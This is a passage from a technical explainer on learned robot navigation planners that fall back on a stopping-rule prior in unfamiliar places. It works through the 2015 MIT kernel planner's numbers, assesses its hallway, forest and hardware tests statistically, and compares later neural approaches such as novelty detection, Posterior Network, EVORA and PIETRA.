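The baseline planner checks an actual emergency stop, which may curve, whereas the prior uses the straight free path ahead, averaged over several points along the action. Near a corner, the straight path may be short even though a curved stop would fit, which makes the prior stricter than the baseline. Averaging can also make it more lenient. Suppose the free path measures 3, 2 and 1 metres at three successive points. The average of 2 metres is enough to brake from 4 m/s at the 5 m/s² used earlier, which takes 1.6 metres, but the car has only 1 metre left at the end of the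 action. Using the distance at the last point instead would avoid this error.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not the car's real settings. A car can cover the next 2 metres at 4 m/s or 2 m/s, with 1 metre of clear space after that. With the braking rate and delay from the earlier table of stopping distances, it needs 2 metres to stop from 4 m/s and 0.6 metres from 2 m/s. The fast action breaks the stopping rule and gets α = 3 and β = 2. The slow action obeys the rule and is assumed to have no risk.

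The fast action takes 0.5 seconds and the slow one takes 1 second. The slow action is therefore better if J_c times the fast action's risk is more than 0.5 seconds.

| | Unfamiliar place | Familiar place |
|---|---|---|
| N_eff | 0.1 | 100 |
| Weighted collisions among the examples | 0 | 1 |
| Risk of the fast action | 3/5.1 = 0.59 | 4/105 = 0.038 |
| Slow action wins if J_c exceeds | about 0.85 s | about 13 s |
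| Total cost of the fast action if J_c = 5 s | 3.44 s | 0.69 s |
| Total cost of the slow action | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |

Setting the penalty J_c to 5 seconds makes the car drive fast in the familiar place and slowly in the unfamiliar one. Any value between 0.85 and 13 seconds has the same effect, so the penalty does not need fine-tuning here.

The example leaves out the estimated time to goal. If both actions end at the same point and the planner bases the estimate on the car's present speed, the estimate is the same for both and makes no difference. If the planner instead used the speed at the end of each action, a goal 10 metres farther on would add 2.5 seconds to the advantage of driving fast. This would raise both thresholds sixfold, to about 5 and 79 seconds, and a J_c of 5 seconds would not quite be enough to slow the car in the unfamiliar place.

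### What the fallback depends on

If the penalty J_c is too small, the prior doesn't affect the car's choice. In the example, with J_c below half a second, the car would choose the fast action even if a crash were certain. The same problem occurred in the hallway simulations by Richter and colleagues. At the lowest penalties, every planner crashed in every trial, including one that used only the prior. At a penalty of 0.25 or more, they all reached the goal.

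That value is much smaller than the 0.85 seconds in the example, but the thresholds depend on the time difference between the available actions. A car moving at 4 m/s cannot slow to 2 m/s instantly, so the actions available at any moment may differ by much less than half a second. If they differed by 0.05 seconds, the thresholds would be 0.085 and 1.3 seconds.

The prior also has to give different risks to different actions. For comparison, Richter and colleagues ran a version with practically no prior, setting α and β to 0.0005 each so that the formula would still give an answer where there were no examples. There, it gave every action a collision probability of 50 per cent. A penalty that is the same for every action cannot affect the choice between them, so the planner picks the quickest. A lack of data does not make this planner cautious by itself, because the control rule uses only the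 average of the posterior, not its width. All the caution therefore has to come from the stopping rule.

The same difficulty can arise with the prior in place if the car enters an unfamiliar area too fast. Braking at 5 m/s² over a 2-metre action slows a car from 8 m/s to about 6.6 m/s, from which it needs another 4.4 metres to stop. If there is less than 4.4 metres of visible free space beyond the action, every available action breaks the rule. If all these actions have α = 3 and β = 2, they have the same risk, so the planner does not favour braking. A designer can avoid this by increasing α as the stopping distance exceeds the free distance by more, so that braking hard lowers the risk even before the car can stop in time.

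N_eff must also fall in unfamiliar places, and whether it does depends on the kernel. The bell-shaped Gaussian kernel never quite reaches zero. An example four standard widths away has a weight of only about 0.0003, but 50,000 such examples add up to an N_eff of 17, more than three times the weight of the prior. Richter and colleagues used an approximation to the Gaussian kernel with finite support, meaning it is exactly zero beyond a certain distance.

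The designer still has to choose that distance. *E2-BKI* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes a mapping method with a kernel that falls to zero at a set radius. Its weight is 0.66 at a quarter of the radius, 0.17 at half and less than 0.01 at three quarters. A thousand examples one radius away therefore contribute nothing. If the designer doubles the radius, the same examples contribute a total weight of 167, and the model treats a place it knew nothing about as familiar. If the radius is too small, the model treats ordinary corners as new, and the car crawls through buildings like the ones it trained in.

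A simulator can generate a hundred similar examples from one bend in one training map, and N_eff counts them the same as examples from a hundred different buildings. Kim and colleagues make a similar criticism of the standard mapping version, which processes each observation independently and treats all of them as equally reliable. The kernel also measures similarity only through the four features, so a new kind of place that happens to produce familiar feature values will not lower N_eff.

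The stopping rule in the prior is a default that data can overrule. Unlike the baseline planner, the learned planner accepts actions that break the rule once it has enough examples of them ending well. Data can also make the planner more cautious than the rule. If the car has room to stop but similar training situations often ended in collisions, the estimated risk rises above zero.

This flexibility comes from expressing the rule as counts. A pseudo-count of zero can still rise, because any nearby crash adds to it. By contrast, *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025), which estimates how safe it is for a robot to bring two objects close together, multiplies a prior probability of safety by a likelihood learned from videos, so if the prior is zero, the estimate stays zero whatever the videos show.

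The reliability of a safety rule that data can overrule depends on the accuracy of the data. If the simulator makes corners look slightly safer than they are, generating more examples won't correct the error and will further reduce the prior's influence. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, address this problem for statistical models in general. They assume that the observed data are only close to what the model describes, and show that the posterior is then approximately the one obtained by raising the likelihood to a fractional power. In their coin-tossing example, n tosses count as 1/(1/n + 1/1250), so 10,000 tosses count as about 1,100, and the count never exceeds 1,250 however many tosses are made.

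The kernel formula has no such ceiling. If the planner capped N_eff at 100, the estimated risk of the fast action in the example could never fall below 3/105, or about 3 per cent, however many simulations succeeded. The car would be somewhat slower but better protected against a faulty simulator.

### Neither familiar nor new

Richter and colleagues found that the value of N_pr made little difference when N_eff was much larger or much smaller than it. Between these extremes, the value matters a great deal. The table shows the fast action again, assuming the same prior risk of 60 per cent and no collisions among the nearby examples.

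| N_eff | Risk if N_pr = 1 | Risk if N_pr = 5 | Risk if N_pr = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At an N_eff of 5, the designer's choice of N_pr changes the estimated risk almost fivefold on the same evidence. If J_c is 5 seconds, the car accepts the fast action when the risk is below 10 per cent, which happens above an N_eff of 5, 25 or 100, depending on which of the three values of N_pr the designer chose.

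The changeover also depends on J_c. With N_pr at 5, the car needs more than 7 collision-free examples to drive fast if J_c is 2 seconds, more than 25 if it is 5 seconds and more than 55 if it is 10. So the changeover from the stopping rule does not happen at a fixed amount of data, nor does it happen when N_eff equals N_pr, even though the data and the prior then have equal weight. Designers who want to know where their robot will start taking risks have to calculate it from N_pr, J_c and the time each action saves.

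In this range, the prior protects the car when a small sample happens to include no crashes. If the true risk of a manoeuvre is 20 per cent, five independent examples will include no crash about a third of the time, and a planner that relied on them alone would estimate the risk as zero. With N_pr at 5 and J_c at 5 seconds, the car would need 25 examples without a crash before driving fast, which has about a 0.4 per cent chance of happening.

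This calculation assumes that the examples closely match the present situation, but N_eff is a sum, so many poor matches can produce the same value as a few close ones. With the mapping kernel described above, an N_eff of 25 could come from 25 nearly identical corners or from more than 3,000 examples at three quarters of the radius, none of them much like the corner ahead. Suppose the car trained at up to 6 m/s and is now evaluating an action at 7 m/s. All its nearby examples are slower, and so probably safer. Their average will tend to understate the risk, and enough of them can still outweigh the prior.

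## Did the fallback work on ground the robot had not trained on?

The fallback worked in simulation. Richter and colleagues trained the 2015 planner on data from hallways only, then ran it on 25 random maps that combined hallways with forest. It reached the goal on all 25 with the stopping rule in its prior and on 3 without it. They also measured its speed in hallways like the training ones and drove a real car through MIT buildings, but those tests provide less evidence about the fallback.

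### Familiar hallways

*Markov Chain Hallway and Poisson Forest Environment Generating Distributions* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) describes the random generators that produced the test maps. The hallway generator joins straight segments and turns. In the tests, a straight segment led into a turn 40 per cent of the time. Turns alternate in pairs, two left and then two right, so the hallway never crosses itself. Each hallway was 2.5 metres wide. The model was trained on one hallway map and tested on 25 others.

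Richter and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations on those 25 maps, varying the collision penalty J_c. They compared a planner that had both the training data and the prior with two planners that each had only one of them. None of the three crashed once J_c was above 0.25.

At 0.25, both planners with training data drove about 80 per cent faster than the baseline planner on the same maps, enough to cut a 20-second trip over the same distance to about 11 seconds. They also broke the stopping rule by an average of 5.75 metres, which is how much more visible free space they would have needed to stop. A car that is 5.75 metres short and braking fully, at the illustrative 5 m/s² used earlier, would still be doing about 7.6 m/s when it crossed the frontier.

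The car was relying heavily on the hallway continuing, which it always did in these maps because the generator makes no dead ends, closed doors or furniture. A blind corner was therefore dangerous only to a car going too fast to make the turn. The 5.75 metres measure how far the stopping rule overstates the danger in hallways of this kind, and the figure would be different in an office with fire doors.

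The planner with data alone was as fast and as safe as the one that also had the prior, because each prediction drew on about 100 relevant examples and the prior's five pseudo-counts had little effect. These trials therefore support the learned model but don't test the fallback. The planner with the prior alone is more informative about the fallback, because the full planner reduces to it when it has no relevant data. It broke the stopping rule by much less, and its speed approached the baseline's as J_c increased, as intended.

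Janson and colleagues found that the 2015 planner crashed on roughly 5 per cent of 1,000 random hallway maps. Their tests used narrower hallways and weaker brakes, which may explain the crash rate. But 25 maps are also too few to rule out a rate of that size, because a planner that fails on 5 per cent of maps has a 28 per cent chance of completing 25 without a failure.

### From the hallway into the trees

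The forest generator scatters trees at random, on average one for every 20 square metres, and each tree is a circle with a radius of 1 metre. A straight line from a random free point runs 10 metres on average before it meets a tree, and about half of all such lines end within 7.2 metres, which is the stopping distance from 8 m/s in the earlier table. A car at that speed often can't stop before reaching a tree directly ahead, even though it can see the tree.

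Both planners in this test were trained on hallway data and had a J_c of 0.5. Richter and colleagues plot one run of each. Without the prior, the effective data count N_eff drops to almost zero when the car enters the forest, and the car accelerates to full speed and hits a tree. With the prior, the total of real and imaginary examples never drops below 5, and the car gets through.

The planner accelerates when it has no information because it gives every action the same 50 per cent risk. That adds half of J_c to the cost of each action, so the costs differ only by the time each action takes.

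An invented example uses the real penalty of 0.5 seconds. A car moving through the forest at 4 m/s can speed up, hold its speed or brake over the next 2 metres, with 1.5 metres of clear space after that. With a braking rate of 5 m/s² and a 0.1-second delay, it can stop in that space only if it brakes to 3 m/s first. As in the earlier example, the prior assigns a 60 per cent risk to actions that break the stopping rule and no risk to those that obey it. The estimated time to goal is the same for all three actions, so the example omits it.

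| Next 2 metres | Time | Total cost without the prior | Total cost with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 5 m/s | 0.44 s | 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69 s | 0.44 + 0.30 = 0.74 s |
| Hold 4 m/s | 0.50 s | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 s | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 s |
| Brake to 3 m/s | 0.57 s | 0.57 + 0.25 = 0.82 s | 0.57 + 0 = 0.57 s |

Without the prior, the car faces the same kind of choice at each round of planning and speeds up each time, until it reaches its limit. Raising J_c would add the same amount to all three rows.

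The planner checks each 2-metre action against known obstacles, but this doesn't prevent the crash, because a fast-moving car can't stop within 2 metres. A car travelling at 8 m/s that starts braking 2 metres from a tree hits it at about 6.6 m/s, unless it can swerve.

A second problem occurs at the edge of the familiar region, where there is very little data. If the only example in range has a kernel weight of 0.01, and α and β are both 0.0005, the example outweighs the prior ten to one. The predicted risk is 0.0005/0.011, or about 5 per cent, if that example ended safely, and about 95 per cent if it ended in a crash. The car's behaviour then depends on a single event that hardly resembles its situation. With a prior worth five pseudo-counts and a prior risk of 60 per cent, the same example moves the prediction by about a tenth of a percentage point.

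### Was it a fair comparison?

The gap between 3 successes and 25 is far too large to be luck. If both planners drove the same maps, the prior did better on all 22 where the outcomes differed. A fair coin would land heads 22 times in a row about once in 4 million attempts.

The gap shows that a learned planner needs a safety rule in the forest, but it provides no evidence that blending the rule into the probabilities works better than switching to the baseline planner when data is scarce. The planner without the prior had no way to be careful once its data ran out, so almost any sensible rule for unfamiliar places would have beaten it. A stronger rival would have been a planner that hands control to the baseline planner whenever N_eff falls below some threshold, and it might also have reached the goal on all 25 maps.

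This test also leaves out the baseline planner. The baseline would presumably have got through the forest too, since it always keeps its ability to stop, but the learned planner should be faster on the hallway stretches. Richter and colleagues report no speed comparison with the baseline on the hybrid maps, so they measured only safety there. They also didn't run a planner trained on forest data, which would have shown how much the fallback slows the robot among the trees.

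The two headline results also come from different penalty settings. The 80 per cent speed gain in hallways was at J_c = 0.25, at the edge of the range without crashes, and the forest runs used twice that penalty. A higher penalty makes the planner favour actions with a lower estimated risk, so the setting that worked in the forest probably gave a speed gain somewhat below 80 per cent in hallways. It is unknown whether the fallback would have worked in the forest at 0.25.

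### What 25 clean runs can rule out

A planner that fails with probability p completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to work out how dangerous a medical treatment could be when no patient in a small trial has been harmed. They look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For 25 runs,

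(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

The forest result is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a planner that crashes on up to about 11 per cent of maps. The stricter two-sided interval raises that limit to 13.7 per cent for 25 successes in 25 runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the same calculation to give a lower bound of 83.2 per cent on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. To push the one-sided limit below 1 per cent, Richter and colleagues would have needed 299 runs without a crash. Simulated runs take few resources, so this would have been feasible.

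The calculation also assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same source, a condition that *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying learned controllers, states for this kind of bound. The 11 per cent limit therefore applies only to maps from this generator, with this density and size of tree, and not to a warehouse, a car park or even a thicker forest.

The number of different environments tested matters more than the number of runs, because the fallback is claimed to work in kinds of places the robot has never seen. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that a claim that a robot hand can grasp unfamiliar objects should be judged by how many objects were tested, regardless of how often the hand tried each one. By that standard, the 1,600 hallway simulations count as 25 hallways, and the forest test counts as 25 forests but only one unfamiliar kind of environment.

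In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) raise this issue about the MIT work and other learned controllers, which they call impressive in demonstrations but hard to guarantee outside the training environments. Their method computes a guarantee from the training environments, without a separate test. A simulated ground vehicle trained in 1,000 obstacle fields was guaranteed to cross, on average, at least 87.9 per cent of new ones without a collision. For a small drone the figure was 88.6 per cent, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

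These guarantees are close to the 88.7 per cent success rate that 25 clean runs support at 95 per cent confidence. They also share its main restriction, because the basic method assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. Majumdar and colleagues extend the method to test environments from a different distribution. But the fallback is meant for places that nobody anticipated when collecting the data, and it is hard to see how any sample of known places could give a success rate for those.

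### The real car

In the hardware tests, the car estimated its position by combining data from a motion sensor and a lidar that scans in a single flat plane. All of its training data came from a simulated hallway, so every real building differed from that data in some way.

In the laboratory run described at the start, the learned planner took 11.5 seconds and the baseline took 23.7. Obstacles hid much of the free space from the lidar, which is the worst case for a planner that must be able to stop within the space it can see. Richter and colleagues attribute the learned planner's speed to its hallway data. If so, what it learned in simulated hallways carried over to a real room full of obstacles. But they don't report N_eff for this run, so it isn't clear how closely the laboratory matched the hallway data.

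The fallback reportedly worked during a run through the Stata Center, an MIT building where straight hallways open into large irregular halls. Each prediction drew on about 100 effective examples in the hallways and none in the halls. The data's share of the prediction therefore went from about 95 per cent to zero and back again during a drive of roughly half a minute. The car completed the drive safely, relying on the prior alone where it had no relevant data. The features probably explain the drop, because open halls produce longer distances ahead than a 2.5-metre hallway usually does.

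The run shows that a robot can meet conditions outside its training data without leaving the building, which is a good practical reason to have a fallback. It is weaker evidence that the fallback prevented a collision. The stopping rule restrains the car only when visible free space is short, and a large open hall has plenty. The car's top speed in the building was 8.2 m/s, in a separate successful trial. At that speed it would need about 7.5 metres to stop, using the illustrative figures. Where the lidar detected more free space than that, the prior would have set the risk to zero and let the car continue at full speed. A car without the prior might have crossed the same halls safely, and Richter and colleagues report no such run for comparison.

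They also give no count of hardware runs or failures, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate. Even a count would need careful interpretation because, as *Physical AI* notes, trials on one robot may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator. Richter's 2017 thesis describes the work as collision-free navigation at up to twice the speed of conventional planners, which matches the laboratory times.

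The hardware tests do cover one gap in the simulations. The planner's underlying model assumes a noiseless sensor, exact knowledge of the car's position and a map in which nothing moves. The real car still drove at over 8 m/s with real lidar readings and an estimated position. The tests did not include moving obstacles such as people.

The car never drove in a real forest. The simulated trees are clean circles 2 metres across on a flat map, which are easy for a lidar to detect. Among real trees, a planar lidar could miss a low log or a branch above its scanning plane, and on uneven ground it would sometimes point at the soil or the sky. The ground would also affect how the car moves, but Richter and colleagues assumed in their 2014 car model that the wheels never slip. If wet leaves halved the car's braking rate, its braking distance would double, and a stopping rule that still used the indoor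 rate would allow speeds from which the car could not stop in time.

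## How can a neural network fall back in the same way?

The 2015 planner could count similar examples because Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy had reduced each situation to four numbers. Counting doesn't work for camera images, which consist of thousands of numbers. Later systems, which use neural networks to process images or terrain maps, restore the fallback in one of two ways. In some, a second network checks whether the input is familiar, and if it isn't, the robot ignores the learned model and drives cautiously. In others, the network estimates how much training data supports its prediction, and a formula much like the 2015 one combines that prediction with a prior.

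### Why counting neighbours fails on images

As Richter points out in his thesis, a camera is useful because images contain information from well beyond the range at which a robot can measure the shape of its surroundings densely and accurately. A network that processes images also learns its own features, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

The kernel, however, works only when there are training examples near the present input. Suppose each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an example counts as near if every feature is within 0.1 of its present value. With four features, 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, of the examples are near, so a training set of 50,000 contains about 80 of them. With ten features, the expected number is 0.005. A small greyscale image of 60 by 160 pixels has 9,600 features, so the expected number is practically zero for any training set anyone could collect.

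Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be alike, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. But the difficulty is real, and is known as the curse of dimensionality. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) gives it as a reason not to estimate how common an image is directly from the raw input, and notes that some models that did so could not tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

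Comparing pixels is also a poor measure of how different two images look. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) compares a road image with a brightened copy and a copy with random noise added. The mean squared difference from the original was almost the same for both, at 90.6 and 91.7. A similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, with 1 for identical images, gave 0.98 for the brightened copy and 0.64 for the noisy one. A pixel-based kernel would treat the two copies as about equally far from the original, although a driver would hardly notice the brightening.

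A neural network can learn to ignore brightness if brightness doesn't affect the outcome. But like the 2014 planner, it keeps no record of its training examples, so it returns a collision probability for a forest just as it does for a hallway.

### Switching when the reconstruction is bad

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) left the collision-predicting network unchanged and added a novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them.

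Chen and colleagues later built a small one that shows the principle. It takes an image of 9,600 pixels and passes it through layers of 64, 16 and 64 units before producing 9,600 pixels again. Sixteen numbers can't describe an arbitrary picture. They can describe a picture of a particular kind of road fairly well if the layers on either side encode what such pictures have in common. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

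error = (1/K) Σ (x_k − y_k)²,

where K is the number of pixels, x_k is the brightness of a pixel in the original and y_k its brightness in the reconstruction. This needs no labels, because each image is its own target.

An autoencoder trained on images of hallways learns their regularities, such as the long straight edges where walls meet the floor. It has no compact way to encode the branches in a picture of trees, so it reconstructs the picture badly. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training images and that the collision network therefore had nothing similar to learn from.

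According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy set the threshold at the 99th percentile of reconstruction error across all training images. At each decision, the planner uses the collision network if the current image's error is below this threshold, and the robot reverts to what Richter and Roy call a safe prior behaviour if it is above.

The rule flags 1 per cent of the training images as novel. On a robot that processes ten images a second, that is an average of one false alarm every ten seconds, even in a familiar building, although false alarms would probably cluster because successive images are similar. A higher threshold would cause fewer interruptions but miss more novel images. The exact threshold mattered little in the hallway tests, where familiar and novel images produced clearly separate errors. Richter and Roy warned that the method would not work well when training images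 vary more, as pictures of real roads do.

Richter and Roy used a second network rather than have the first one estimate its own uncertainty. They thought such estimates might be inaccurate for inputs very different from the training data, which are the inputs the fallback has to handle.

The switch made the robot 50 per cent faster than the safe baseline policy in familiar types of environment, enough to cut a 20-second drive to about 13 seconds. In a novel environment, the robot is no faster, because it follows the baseline policy. The 50 per cent figure isn't comparable with the 2015 planner's gain in simulated hallways.

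Driving cautiously lets a robot safely collect training data in unfamiliar places. Richter and Roy used the cautious behaviour this way, and Richter's thesis describes a robot that starts with no training. At first every image is novel, so the robot drives cautiously everywhere. After it retrains both networks on the data it has recorded, the places it has driven through become familiar and it can drive faster there.

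The retraining depends on self-supervised labels, which the robot derives from its own records without a person marking each image. Once a robot has photographed a corner and driven round it, it has mapped the space hidden in the photograph, so a program could work out which manoeuvres would have ended at a wall. The robot can therefore learn from buildings that nobody has already mapped.

The autoencoder scores only the image, while N_eff, the 2015 planner's count of relevant examples, also depends on the action, because one of its four features is the speed at the end of the manoeuvre. The autoencoder therefore scores a corridor that the robot has photographed many times as familiar at any speed, including speeds for which the collision network has no examples. If a robot builds its training set by driving slowly, the images will become familiar before the collision network has been trained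 on fast manoeuvres, unless the labelling also covers fast manoeuvres that the robot didn't perform.

### Pseudo-counts from a neural network

A blend needs a quantity to serve as N_eff. Evidential networks provide it by outputting pseudo-counts for each possible outcome instead of a single probability. These pseudo-counts are the parameters of a beta distribution when there are two outcomes, or of its generalisation, the Dirichlet distribution, when there are more. The predicted probability of an outcome is its share of the total count.

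Early versions learned to output high counts for familiar inputs and low counts for unfamiliar ones, so they needed unfamiliar inputs for training. Charpentier and colleagues object that no set of examples can represent every kind of unfamiliar input. They also found that without such examples, these networks became more confident as inputs got farther from the training data.

Their own method, called Posterior Network, trains only on familiar data. It works in three steps:

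1. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, converts the input into a short list of numbers z, the learned features.
2. For each outcome c, a second model estimates the density P(z|c), which is high where training examples with that outcome are packed closely together and low elsewhere.
3. The pseudo-count for the outcome is N_c × P(z|c), where N_c is the number of training examples with that outcome. The prior adds 1 to every count.

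The density model is a normalizing flow. It starts from a simple bell-shaped distribution and reshapes it to match the data through a series of reversible steps. The model calculates how much each step stretches or squeezes the space, because stretching a region to twice its size halves the density there.

A probability density must add up to 1 over the whole space. Training raises the density around the examples, which lowers it everywhere else, so the network gives unfamiliar inputs low counts without having trained on any. Charpentier and colleagues describe N, the size of the training set, as a budget of certainty that the model has to distribute.

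Suppose a training set contains 900 escapes and 100 crashes. If the densities at a familiar corner are 0.5 for escapes and 0.2 for crashes, the pseudo-counts are 450 and 20. The prior adds 1 to each, so the estimated risk is 21/472, or 4.4 per cent. If both densities are 0.0001 in an unfamiliar forest, the pseudo-counts fall to 0.09 and 0.01, and the estimated risk rises to 1.01/2.1, or 48 per cent.

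Every other action in the forest would also get about 48 per cent. The same kind of flat prior let the 2015 planner speed up among the trees. A Posterior Network gives a robot a good signal that data is lacking, but someone still has to decide how the robot should respond.

The pseudo-counts rank inputs by familiarity, but an output of 450 doesn't mean that 450 similar examples exist. In the kernel formula, each example contributes between 0 and 1, so N_eff can never exceed the number of examples. A density has no such upper limit, and its size depends on how the encoder scales its features. In the published meta-review of *Posterior Network* (NeurIPS 2020), the meta-reviewer praised the idea but asked for a fuller discussion of the limitations of encoders and normalizing flows.

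### Avoiding unfamiliar ground

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to off-road driving. Its network predicts traction, which is the robot's actual speed divided by the speed its controller commands. The robot can measure traction as it drives, so its own measurements serve as the training labels. In one example, a person drove a wheeled robot for ten minutes while it recorded traction 20 times a second.

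The network takes the height and type of the ground as input and outputs a pseudo-count for each of several bins of traction values. A robot may get through a patch of tall grass or be stopped by it, and the bins can represent both possibilities, while a single average would not.

EVORA's prior is flat, so it assigns equal probability to every traction value on unfamiliar ground. The planner simulates routes using the average traction over the worst share of outcomes. If that share is one half, a flat distribution from 0 to 1 gives a traction of 0.25. The planner would then predict that a robot will reach a quarter of its commanded speed on any unfamiliar surface, whether smooth tarmac or a bog. Unlike the 2015 rule, which used only an average, this planner is more careful when the prediction is more spread out, but the spread doesn't help it choose between two unfamiliar surfaces.

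Cai and colleagues therefore added a threshold. If the density of a patch's learned features is below a chosen percentile of the densities in the training set, the planner treats the patch as out-of-distribution and adds a penalty to any route across it. This raised the success rate in simulation and reduced the number of times a person had to intervene with the real robots.

A robot can avoid unfamiliar areas as long as it has another route, but a robot that has just entered an unfamiliar building has no familiar area to return to.

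### A physics model in the prior

A year later, much of the same group replaced the flat prior with a useful one. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, wrote a simple physics model of the ground and put its predictions into the network's formula as pseudo-counts. For a terrain patch o, the predicted distribution is

p(o) = (n_phys × p_phys(o) + n_o × p_net(o)) / (n_phys + n_o).

Here p_phys is the physics model's prediction, and n_phys is the number of pseudo-counts supporting it. p_net is the network's prediction, and n_o is its evidence, which is the density of the patch's learned features multiplied by a fixed budget.

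The kernel formula of 2015 has the same form. Writing f_prior for the risk that the stopping rule assigns and f_data for the weighted share of crashes among the nearby examples, it becomes

f_c = (N_pr × f_prior + N_eff × f_data) / (N_pr + N_eff).

| Role in the formula | Kernel planner (2015) | PIETRA (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior's prediction | Risk from the stopping rule, α/(α + β) | Traction and tilt from the physics model |
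| Prior's strength | α + β = 5 | n_phys, for example 12, one per bin |
| Data's prediction | Weighted share of crashes among nearby examples | Output of the network |
| Amount of data | Sum of kernel weights, N_eff | Density of learned features times a budget, n_o |
| Measure of similarity | Distance in four hand-chosen features | Density in features the encoder has learned |

The kernel planner and PIETRA differ in a way the algebra doesn't show. In the kernel planner, f_data and N_eff come from the same examples, so when there are no relevant examples, there is no data prediction that could be wrong. PIETRA's network produces a prediction for every patch, however unfamiliar, and only a low n_o keeps that prediction out of the result.

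In the physics model, traction on dirt falls linearly from 1 on level ground to 0 at a maximum slope. On vegetation, it falls in the same way with plant height, reaching 0 at a maximum height. That maximum was 20 centimetres in the hardware tests, so a 10-centimetre bush gives a traction of 0.5. The model calculates the robot's tilt from the difference in ground height between pairs of wheels. It makes a separate estimate for each of the four wheels and combines them into one distribution. It also mixes in a small share of the flat distribution in case its estimates are wrong.

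A stopping rule is cautious by design, but a physics model's predictions can be too optimistic. PIETRA's caution comes from its planner, which forbids routes whose predicted roll or pitch exceeds a limit and always judges routes by the worst share of their predicted outcomes. The fallback's safety therefore depends on how accurate the physics model is.

During training, Cai and colleagues also penalised the network for departing from the physics model, though less than for departing from the data. This makes the network more likely to give sensible answers on ground slightly different from the training data, where n_o may still be high.

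They tested the predictions on simulated rocky terrain, using 30 maps, each 50 metres on a side. They trained only on the smoother half of the ground in the training maps and made the test maps more rugged. They measured error with the squared earth mover's distance, which grows with how much probability would have to move between bins to match the truth, and how far.

| Method | Error on familiar ground | Error on OOD ground |
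|---|---|---|
| Physics model alone | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Network alone | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| Network trained with the physics penalty, no prior | 2.68 | 3.02 |
| EVORA, flat prior | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| EVORA, switching to the physics model on OOD ground | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| EVORA, with the physics model as prior | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| PIETRA, physics prior and physics penalty | 2.68 | 2.78 |

PIETRA's error on OOD ground is 17 per cent lower than EVORA's and 10 per cent lower than that of the physics model alone. EVORA did worse there than a network with no fallback at all. Its evidence fell as it should, but the formula then replaced a mediocre prediction with a flat distribution, whose own error is 4.35. Recognising unfamiliar ground made the forecast worse because there was nothing good to fall back on. (EVORA's planner avoids such ground, so its forecasts there matter less to it.)

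The network alone did about as well as the physics model when results were averaged over all out-of-distribution terrain, which includes plenty of ground only a little rougher than the training data. It did poorly on the roughest ground.

This experiment also includes the comparison that was missing from the 2015 forest test. The switching version of EVORA used the physics model whenever the density was lower than any in the training data, while the blending version used the formula. Neither had the physics penalty. Blending had an error of 2.87 and switching 2.95, a gap well outside the variation of about 0.01 between training runs. But switching had already reduced the error from 3.35, achieving five sixths of the improvement that blending did, so having a decent fallback mattered more than how it was combined with the network. The experiment tried only one threshold, and a stricter one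 might have narrowed the gap.

Blending should do well on this measure because the error is the square of a quantity that changes linearly with the prediction. This means a blend's error can't exceed the weighted average of the two models' errors, and it is often much lower. Suppose the true traction is 0.5, the network predicts 0.7 and the physics model predicts 0.4. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01. An even blend predicts 0.55 and has a squared error of 0.0025, because the two mistakes partly cancel. When both models err on the same side, the blend's prediction lands between theirs, and the better model alone would have a lower error.

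Better forecasts helped the robots too, though by how much is less certain. In simulated drives of 40 metres across the rugged test maps, PIETRA had the best success rate and the shortest times. The hardware tests used a radio-controlled car 33 centimetres long in an indoor arena of 9.6 by 8 metres, with artificial turf, fake bushes and a skateboard ramp. The training data was ten minutes of manual driving on flat concrete and turf, so the bushes and the ramp were OOD. Each method drove 20 times:

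- PIETRA failed once, when the car drove off the side of the ramp too early and tilted too far.
- EVORA failed three times. It took wide turns to avoid the bushes and the ramp, and the turns carried it out of the arena.
- The physics model alone failed four times. Two of the failures were tilts at the ramp, and in the other two the car narrowly missed the goal and left the arena, because the model overestimated the traction of the floor.

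These counts are too small to rank the methods. If PIETRA and the physics model were equally reliable, PIETRA would still have at most one of their five failures about 17 per cent of the time. The causes of the failures are more informative. The physics model erred on the plain concrete floor, where the network had data and could have corrected it. EVORA's failures came from its caution, since a detour can also go wrong.

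PIETRA's tests were all at low speed. The simulated robot in the navigation tests could go no faster than 1 m/s, the speed to which the 2015 baseline planner slowed the MIT car at a blind corner. The hardware arena was too short for a high-speed run, and an external motion-capture system supplied the car's position. The main dangers were slipping, tipping and getting stuck. PIETRA is good evidence that a written prior can improve a network's forecasts on unfamiliar ground, but it doesn't show how such a network would cope with a blind corner at 6 m/s.

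### Traffic rules as pseudo-counts

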